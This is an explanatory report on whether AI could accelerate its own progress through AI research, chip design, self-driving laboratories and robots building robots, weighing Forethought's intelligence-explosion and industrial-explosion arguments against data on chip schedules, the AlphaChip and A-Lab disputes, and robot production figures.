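The agents did all of this work on computers, without a robot, where they could read the code, run it and see the error message, so their results aren't evidence of physical skill. Their success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A high success rate on one kind of digital task is a poor guide to performance on another, and an even worse guide to physical tasks such as assembling a gearbox. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI itself says people are still central to AI development.

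The record shows that AI could reach this level without robots collecting data for it. It doesn't prove that text alone is enough, because leading models also learn from pictures.

### Could a shortage of physical data stop an intelligence explosion?

Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research so much that years' worth of advances happen in a short time, which they call an intelligence explosion. A common objection is that AI would run out of data, particularly about the physical world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

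The argument is that AI can keep improving at AI research inside a data centre, without a growing supply of recordings from outside, because better software gets the same ability from less computing power and less data. Eventually AI would find a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies would then collect real-world data quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

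Forethought accepts that there will be delays. Models now learn new techniques from millions of articles and programs that people wrote, but nobody will have written any about techniques that AI has only just invented. Data better than the best human work will also be harder to produce than copies of that work. But if these delays lengthen every stage by the same proportion, progress still accelerates. For example, if successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each still takes less time than the last.

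That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the first advance took 1.5 times as long as expected, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, each would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant handicap but no measurements. It also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the start, because what models learn by trial and error still transfers poorly from one task to another.

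The step from digital work to physical work is the most doubtful. Forethought argues that ways of learning transfer well even when trained networks don't, and gives the example of humans, whose way of learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for mathematics. But that is a transfer from physical tasks to abstract ones, and the forecast depends on the reverse. A better precedent is the Transformer, the network design behind language models, which engineers developed for text and now use to control robots. It still needs a lot of data to learn robot control, as the curves for robot learning show, so a method may work in a new field without being efficient in it. Learning from few examples requires good assumptions about what the examples have in common, and assumptions that suit computer code may not suit physical effects such as friction.

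Forethought replies that companies can test for this. They could develop methods on some digital tasks, try them on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and keep those that transfer. That would catch many failures, but the physical trials would take as long as the physical process does. The proposed recordings would also not capture forces, such as how hard an electrician turns a screw. Companies may also refuse to share their data, although Forethought expects high prices or exclusive agreements to persuade most of them.

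These objections apply mainly to how soon AI could do physical work. They are much weaker evidence that AI would stop getting better at software, where it can generate its own practice. Forethought considers a shortage of computing power the more serious threat to progress in software. Some software improvements help only when models also get larger, and Forethought says this could "very plausibly" block the explosion.

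### Which abilities need physical data?

AI systems evidently learned to do mathematics, programming and a growing share of AI research without data from robots. They also learned most facts about the physical world without it, because people had already written those facts down. Training on images probably helps models reason about space, though models trained without images also improve at this as they get larger.

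Skilled movement is different, as GPT-6 Astra's trouble with precise tasks suggests. A model can learn from a textbook how friction works, but not how well a particular worn rubber fingertip will grip a particular oily screw. Somebody has to measure that, or the robot has to find out by trying. A model also needs this kind of data to judge how an unfamiliar object will bend, or to notice from a vibration that a bearing is about to fail.

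Physical data can also be essential for problems that don't involve movement. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of proteins using about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades, mostly with X-rays. Neither more reasoning about existing text nor more data from robots folding boxes could have replaced these laboratory measurements. If physical data is to speed up AI and science more broadly, the most valuable robots may therefore be those that run experiments.

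## Can AI and automated laboratories speed up research on hardware?

If AI speeds up the design, testing and manufacture of the chips it runs on, better chips give the next AI systems more computing power. OpenAI (2026) describes such a feedback loop with Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design, and the company expects the chip to help run later models.

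The table follows one turn of this loop. Tape-out is the point at which the finished design goes to the factory.

| Step | When | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a team and choosing an architecture | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| Writing and checking the circuits, up to tape-out | To November 2025 | 9 months |
| Making, testing and programming the first chips | To the planned first use at the end of 2026 | 13 months |
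| Raising production | Through 2027, with most chips due late in the year | 12 months |
| Training the next model | Early 2028 | 3 months |

Most of these dates come from Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026). ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the nine months ran from the first circuit code to tape-out. The training time is an estimate from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

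The whole turn takes about 44 months, and OpenAI's widely quoted nine months for writing and checking the circuits is about a fifth of that. If this work would have taken 18 months without AI, the turn would have taken 53 months, which means AI would have made it about 1.2 times faster. Even if AI did this work instantly, the other steps would still take 35 months.

Nobody knows how much AI contributed to OpenAI's nine-month schedule. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. Engineers have also built chips quickly without AI. Google designed, checked, built and installed its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU),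 in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), though that chip was much simpler than Jalapeño.

The last step is also less direct than it appears in the table. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for training new models and still depends on Nvidia and others for that. But Jalapeño can free other chips for training, and could run the many attempts models make when they learn by trial and error.

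### Faster design or better chips?

A shorter design time brings the next chip sooner, while a better design makes it more powerful. To compare the two, suppose chip performance doubles every two years. Finishing a chip three months early is then equivalent to improving its performance by about 9%, and a 3% improvement is equivalent to finishing about one month early.

Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, but about the same per dollar.

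AI's measured contribution to that gain is small. It shrank the area of the chip's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10% and the area of another arithmetic unit by 8%. On Google's first TPU, arithmetic circuits took up 30% of the chip. If the matrix engine takes up a similar share of Jalapeño, the 10% reduction freed about 3% of the chip. Most of Jalapeño's lead probably comes from fast new memory and an architecture that keeps data close to where the chip uses it.

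AI has made larger gains in the software that runs on chips. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than programs written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. These improvements require no manufacturing, so they can be used on chips that are already installed.

Google has measured a complete loop of this kind, in which its Gemini language models helped to speed up Gemini's own training. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically, and gives the best ones back to the models to improve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of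 it, however large, could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the simplified circuit into a TPU. By May 2026, the company was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google hasn't published how much faster or more efficient the resulting chips are.

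Other chip designers can now buy similar tools. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which supply most chip-design software, all offer AI agents but define "autonomous" differently. These agents all rely on the older design tools. Synopsys planned to make its seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

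### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, an earlier Google system, has been used for more products than any of these tools, but researchers still disagree about whether it beats older methods. It arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memories. A neural network places the blocks on a grid one at a time, gets a score based on wire length and crowding, and learns by trial and error to raise that score. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, its developers reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in less than six hours.

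In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who developed AlphaChip, report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in the Axion processor. Critics, however, found that older methods worked better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the main critical study had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training too early and had tested outdated designs.

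The critics then repeated their tests for the revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They started from Google's released trained network, used about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, trained for twice as long as usual and added modern designs. Human experts still did better with far less computing power, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Cheng and colleagues add that Google still hasn't released all the data and code needed to reproduce the original results.

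*Nature* investigated the article and upheld it in an addendum. That answers the accusation of misconduct, but doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. Google's use of the layouts shows that its engineers found them good enough for very expensive chips, and Google may have better-trained versions than the public one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the system with faster design and better chips. But the published advantage is shorter wiring, which doesn't necessarily make a chip faster. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Igor Markov, a leading critic, worked for Synopsys, and Andrew Kahng helped to write one of the programs that Google claimed AlphaChip had beaten.

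### How a self-driving laboratory works

Software can check most of a chip design before anyone makes the chip, but each new liquid battery electrolyte or touch-sensitive material needs a physical test. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses these experiments and robots carry them out.

The software usually starts with a few measured recipes and fits a model that predicts the result of every other recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the goal is a battery liquid that conducts well. The model predicts a conductivity of 10 for recipe A, give or take 1, and 9 for recipe B, give or take 3. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 11 for A and 12 for B. The robot then mixes B, which has the lower prediction but might turn out much better. Sensors measure the result, the software updates its model, and the cycle starts again.

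Samples per day is the simplest measure of throughput. *The Evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms* (2021) describes an automated line for solar cells that made 36 samples in a working day, in six batches of six. Each sample held six cells, so the line made 216 cells in total. Better scheduling would have allowed nine batches. The machine that deposits thin layers by evaporation could not have handled more, so a faster robot arm or better AI would not have raised output further.

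*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures of how well the software chooses experiments, which throughput doesn't measure. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same result. If random choice needs 120 experiments and the software needs 20, the factor is 6, the median in published studies. The enhancement factor compares the strategies' best results after the same number of experiments. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and an experienced chemist might need far fewer than 120 experiments.

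Batch size matters too. A laboratory that tests 96 recipes at once has high throughput, but its software can't use the first result to choose the second recipe. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) therefore proposes measures that include efficiency per sample, and tries them on robots that mix liquids to match a colour.

Faster measurement can remove another limit, which is that many chemical systems take measurements only after a reaction has finished. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University instead kept changing the mixture as it flowed through a thin channel, and measured it about every half second. This produced at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method.

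### The A-Lab dispute

A fast automated laboratory still produces wrong results if it misidentifies its samples. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

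A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and many of the products appeared to be known compounds of this kind. The difference can show up as only a few faint lines in the X-ray pattern, and the A-Lab's automatic analysis wasn't reliable enough to tell the two structures apart. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that people could analyse the samples better than the A-Lab had, but defended the project as a demonstration of autonomous work.

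The robots had done what the demonstration required by running day and night and making many of the intended mixtures. The weak part was drawing conclusions from the measurements. A second kind of measurement and more careful software would help, but both take time and reduce the number of samples a day. Another approach is to check results against theory during the search. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes a system called AMASE that does this while it maps which forms a material takes at different temperatures and compositions.

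### From the laboratory to a product

Self-driving laboratories have had clearer success when one quick measurement shows how well an experiment worked. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through about 36,000 experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and had cut the production cost by 40%. The test protein glows, so a light sensor can measure the yield.

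Batteries are more directly relevant to robotics. In 2022 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a robot called Clio to search for battery liquids that allow fast charging. It found six in 42 experiments over two working days, about six times as fast as random search on the same equipment. Small test batteries charged faster with each of the six than with a liquid the researchers had picked beforehand.

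Two days is a tiny part of the time it takes to develop a battery. Testing one over 1,000 cycles takes 83 days if charging and discharging take an hour each. AI can shorten these tests too. In 2020 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles. The team used the predictions to compare 224 ways of charging in 16 days, when full tests would have taken more than 500. A manufacturer would still have to test the final choice in full, because the prediction may be wrong for a battery unlike those in the training data.

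Manufacturing then adds years. John Goodenough's group at Oxford published the material for the positive side of the lithium-ion battery in 1980, and Sony sold the first such batteries in 1991. If a robot had cut a year from the early search, the whole process would have taken ten years instead of eleven.

Unlike with AI chip-design tools, there is no well-documented case of a self-driving laboratory improving a battery, sensor or chip now in use. Companies may keep such successes secret, and materials found since 2022 have had little time to reach a factory. So far, the evidence supports the claim that these laboratories speed up the search for materials, but not that they speed up hardware progress.

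### Three loops that could accelerate

In their Forethought essay, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill consider what would happen if AI took over all of this work. They describe three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the thinking involved in chip research at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to build and run chip factories, including mining the raw materials.

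| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The loops also reinforce one another. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if software and chip technology are automated, and at 90% if chip production is too. These are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought expects AI to automate production last and software first, because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have their own data on it.

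The essay's test for acceleration is whether r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once, is above 1. If it is, each doubling of AI's ability leads to more than one further doubling. In the network model of linked fields, r is α/(1 − β), so r > 1 is equivalent to β + α > 1, the threshold for acceleration when research effort grows at the same rate as knowledge.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. With r = 1.2, which is Forethought's central estimate for software, the next two doublings take 10.7 and 9.5 months. With r = 0.8, they take 14.3 and 17 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The estimated range for software, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes both outcomes.

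### Do ideas get harder to find?

The main objection is that research has diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If every improvement makes the next one harder, automated research might speed up for a while and then stall.

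Forethought's r accounts for this decline. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Effort grew 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. That agrees with Forethought's figure of roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of effort.

Human research effort can't keep growing 18-fold every few decades, but AI researchers run on the chips they improve. At r = 5, the next doubling of chip performance needs only 15% more research effort, while chips that are twice as good could run up to twice as many AI researchers. By this calculation, ideas get harder to find, but the supply of researchers could grow much faster than the research effort needed.

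The calculation depends on the assumption that more thinking can substitute for more of the other inputs. The historical figure of five covers all the inputs to chip research, including laboratories, test chips and factory time. Forethought accepts that counting only the thinking lowers r, and that approaching physical limits lowers it too, but still expects it to stay above 1. If thinking contributed half of the progress, r would be about 2.5. r would fall below 1 only if thinking contributed less than a fifth.

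That apparently comfortable margin could disappear as AI improves. Benjamin Jones's estimates suggest that thinking and experiments are complements in most fields. If so, with equal weights and θ at −1, even unlimited thinking at no cost would only double the speed of research, or quadruple it if laboratories spent the savings on experiments. The chip technology loop might then start above the threshold and drop below it. Self-driving laboratories could prevent this if they cut the cost and duration of experiments, including slow ones such as making a test chip, about as fast as AI cuts those of thinking.

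Forethought argues that AI will automate the quick steps first, then use the gains to shorten the slow ones. It also describes a "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold and then progress slows until chips and factories are ready. That wait could be long. Jalapeño's most AI-assisted step took nine months, and the 25 months of testing and production that follow are mostly physical work.

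The chip production loop depends least on new ideas. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both, so r is 1 even without new inventions. Any improvement in the robots' design then pushes r above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than technology can compensate. Forethought therefore considers this loop the most likely to accelerate, even though it is the slowest. However, it requires robots that can replace people in mines, on construction sites and in some of the world's most complicated factories.

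## How fast could robots build more robots?

Robots that can staff a robot factory add to the workforce that makes the next robots, so production grows with the number already at work. Suppose a robot could build b new robots a year if it did nothing else, robots spend a share s of their time on this, and a share d of them wears out each year. The number of robots, N, then grows at the rate

(dN/dt)/N = sb − d.

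Building a robot here includes all the work behind it, from mining the ore to building the factory. With s = 1, b = 0.69 and no wear, the number of robots doubles every year. The growth rate keeps rising only if b keeps rising, for example because each generation of robots is easier to make than the last.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that such a loop could eventually double the world's physical labour in days or weeks. They call their essay a rough research note. They expect the process to start only after AI has taken over most of the thinking in AI research, and to have three stages.

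In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones record what each person does, and AI systems give advice and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about tenfold in all, combining a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and another twofold gain from office workers who switch to manual jobs. That looks optimistic, because the best firms may owe part of their lead to better machines, and twice as many workers won't produce twice as much if they have to share the same tools.

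In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. Some factories would make parts and others would make the machines that make parts, so together they could reproduce the whole collection without any single robot having to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines do the building. They would replicate faster because small things take less time to make. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and Davidson and Hadshar use this as a guide to how fast replication could get. When a reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that engineers might beat evolution, Davidson agreed that flies don't set an upper limit, but added that flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

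### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar first compare the capital in American factories with what those factories produce. In 2022, manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. (They write billions, but manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an American economy that was worth about $26 trillion that year. The slip doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that output consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need

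5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to make as much capital as they started with.

The estimate drops to a year or less because Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to make the factories two to four times as productive. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but they think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for that. It also leaves out capital outside manufacturing. A robot economy that doubled every year would have to double its mines, power stations and railways as well.

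Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate is how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night works three times as many hours, and they assume that AI control makes each hour twice as productive. The robot therefore does $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

That cost includes only a small charge for the factory, because companies spread the price of a factory over many years. If they normally take ten years and the number of robots doubles every year, each factory has to pay for itself in one year, and its share of a robot's cost becomes ten times as large. Suppose factories account for $30,000 of the $100,000. With a doubling time of T years, a robot's earnings cover its cost when

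240,000T = 70,000 + 30,000 × 10/T,

which gives T ≈ 1.3 years.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years at this point, partly because building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive. They then shorten the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human planning and engineering that may make up half of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the first. Their main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix concludes more loosely that it would take "a few years".

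### From steady growth to acceleration

If robots follow an experience curve, each one takes less work to build as more are made. Once that work has halved, the same workforce can build twice as many robots in the same time, so b doubles. Without wear, the growth rate doubles too.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. The only estimate they found for robots was 1, from the investment company ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling, as they did in solar energy, so they halve after about three doublings. At that rate, making a thousand times as many robots would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000.

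Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 years, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years, or after about five if the growth rate rises smoothly rather than in steps. Physical limits would stop the growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would require 30 doublings, the last of which would take about 17 hours.

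In this example, the number of robots would grow eightfold over the first three years, which would look just like steady growth. It would reach 64 times the starting number after 4.5 years and 512 times after 5.25 years. Anyone who waited for clear evidence of acceleration would have little time left to respond.

The six years depend heavily on both assumptions:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | All doublings fit into this time if the first takes 1 year | If the first takes 5 years |
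|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 50 years |

One reader of the LessWrong version argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built, so costs should fall faster than in past industries. Davidson replied that this would be a one-time gain. If people needed 100 billion robots to cut the doubling time to a month, a superintelligence might need 10 billion, but costs would then follow the same curve.

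A more serious problem, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, is that everything else the robots need has to get cheaper too. If buildings make up half the cost of expansion and never get cheaper, even free robots would only double the growth rate. Construction has a poor record of getting cheaper. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970.

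### What robot factories make now

Growth in the number of industrial robots shows no sign of speeding up so far. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number would double in eight years, while the most recent doubling that Davidson and Hadshar cite took six. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, so annual installations would grow by 7–8% a year.

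Robot installations are growing faster in China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 20%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Almost half went to makers of electronics, metal goods and machinery. These industries also supply robot parts, but most of their output goes into other products.

The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. The research firm Omdia estimates that just over 13,000 were shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), while Interact Analysis estimates that more than 20,000 were produced (Inside Logistics, *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*).

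The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The counters may disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid, such as whether to include a wheeled machine with two arms and a head.

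Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) falls in between, with more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), so the 2026 total will probably exceed the 50,000 that Counterpoint projected in August.

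Few of these robots make anything. Of those shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and the recording of training data, while 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing. That is still progress from an earlier period, when, according to IDC (2026), more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and factories had only early pilots.

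Prices are already far below the $100,000 in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoids and revenue of $1.6 billion in 2026, or about $27,000 each. AgiBot took in nearly $300 million in the first half of the year and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), or at most $31,000 each, since the company also sells other robots.

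A $27,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in six weeks. Today's humanoids do work worth far less than that, because they can't do a labourer's job, and many are small models for stage shows. The low average price is poor evidence of an experience curve, since it partly reflects a shift to smaller and simpler machines.

### How quickly could production expand?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that demand rises sharply at the end of 2027 and that people still run the factories. The last two columns give possible yearly production by the end of 2030.

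| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |

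Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoid robots because companies buy most of them for research or marketing. They consider the figure for four-legged robots more reliable, since customers use those for inspection and security.

Past emergencies give a sense of how much a surge in demand can speed up production. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the surge of the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, though building that industry still took four years. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar boost would take production of humanoid robots from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 10 and 30 million a year three years later.

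The estimates in the table are lower because building factories and making parts takes time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory in China to take six to nine months if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

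The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for force. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Makers of robot arms need them too, so the actual limit is lower.

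Supplies of torque sensors and of the high-resolution encoders that measure joint position would run out at 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of planetary roller screws at 1.5 million. Cameras are not an obstacle, since a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the world's supply.

Factories can make reducers without clean rooms and with far less precision than chips require. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and to grow 10- to 30-fold with one. Better robot hands would use up part of that increase. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers, many of them much smaller than the ones suppliers make now.

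Even with these limits, production in this scenario would grow from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, doubling every six to eight months. That is faster than the first doubling in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, even though no robots build robots here. A boom can grow this quickly because it draws workers, buildings and money from the rest of the economy. Self-replication would matter most once there is little left to draw on. Denain and Rivière left self-replication out because it would start later, but they expect it to speed up production after the first few waves of robots.

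### Robots that already make robots

Robots have helped to build robots for a long time. In 2001, the Japanese company FANUC opened a factory where robots can reportedly build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. Captions in IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) describe Yaskawa robots assembling other robots and a Yaskawa machine smoothing the edges of gears. At ABB's chip factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, small mobile robots carry materials.

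The world's stock of industrial robots has grown by only about 10% a year. Robot makers could build more, but customers don't have enough work that these robots can do. Using robots to build robots would therefore speed up growth only if production were the limit.

Humanoids and other new robots are beginning to do related work. AgiBot's G2 tests the sound, multimedia connections and stray radio emissions of tablets at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang. Counterpoint Research reports that G2 robots are also on car-parts lines, and that Galbot's robots have been tested successfully on production lines at the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* says Tesla and Figure plan to use robots to build their humanoids. Foxconn announced in 2025 that it would put humanoids into a Houston factory that makes AI servers for Nvidia. These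 plans and tests don't yet show that robots have increased the output of robots or servers.

Using robots on the final assembly line would save little labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or roughly 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. The $100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar assume for a robot would pay a labourer for two and a half years. Part of that money goes on things other than labour, but the gap is so wide that most of the work must go into making the gears, motors, chips and metal before final assembly. Robots would therefore speed up production much more by working in those industries than by assembling other robots.

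### Would the loop keep going?

The loop Davidson and Hadshar describe would require robots to do nearly all the physical work. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a reader asked whether today's robots are too clumsy for the hardest steps in building more robots, in which case developing good enough ones might take a decade. One reply was that software has been the bottleneck. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, but touch sensors and hands would still need work.

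Almost complete automation could allow very high robot production. Suppose building a robot takes two and a half years of labour in total, and people still have to do 5% of it. A hundred million people could then do their share of the work for 800 million robots a year. Beyond that point, output could grow only as fast as the human workforce, unless robots took over more of the remaining 5%.

Wages are another weak point, because a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is as scarce as it is now. As robots multiply, they will push down the price of the work they do. Much of a robot's cost is also labour, so that cost should fall too, but the costs of land, ore and electricity may not. The time robots need to build another robot doesn't depend on wages, but if a robot's earnings drop faster than its cost, investors may stop buying robots long before there is any physical reason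 to stop.

Owners may also prefer to spend the proceeds. Davidson pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the essay implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment, while people today reinvest only about 20% of output. If that continued, he wrote, doublings would take five times as long. In the growth formula, s drops from 1 to 0.2, so growth slows from 69% to about 14% a year. If a tenth of the robots and machines also wore out every year, growth would be only about 4%, and doubling would take around 18 years.

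Governments could raise the reinvested share, as they did in the Second World War, and military competition may give them a strong reason to, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. But Davidson and Hadshar leave open the possibility that countries will decide against such rapid expansion.

Powering the robots would not be a problem at first. A billion robots drawing 500 watts each around the clock would use about a seventh of the world's present electricity. But mines, smelters and chip factories would need much more, and power stations and grids take years to build.

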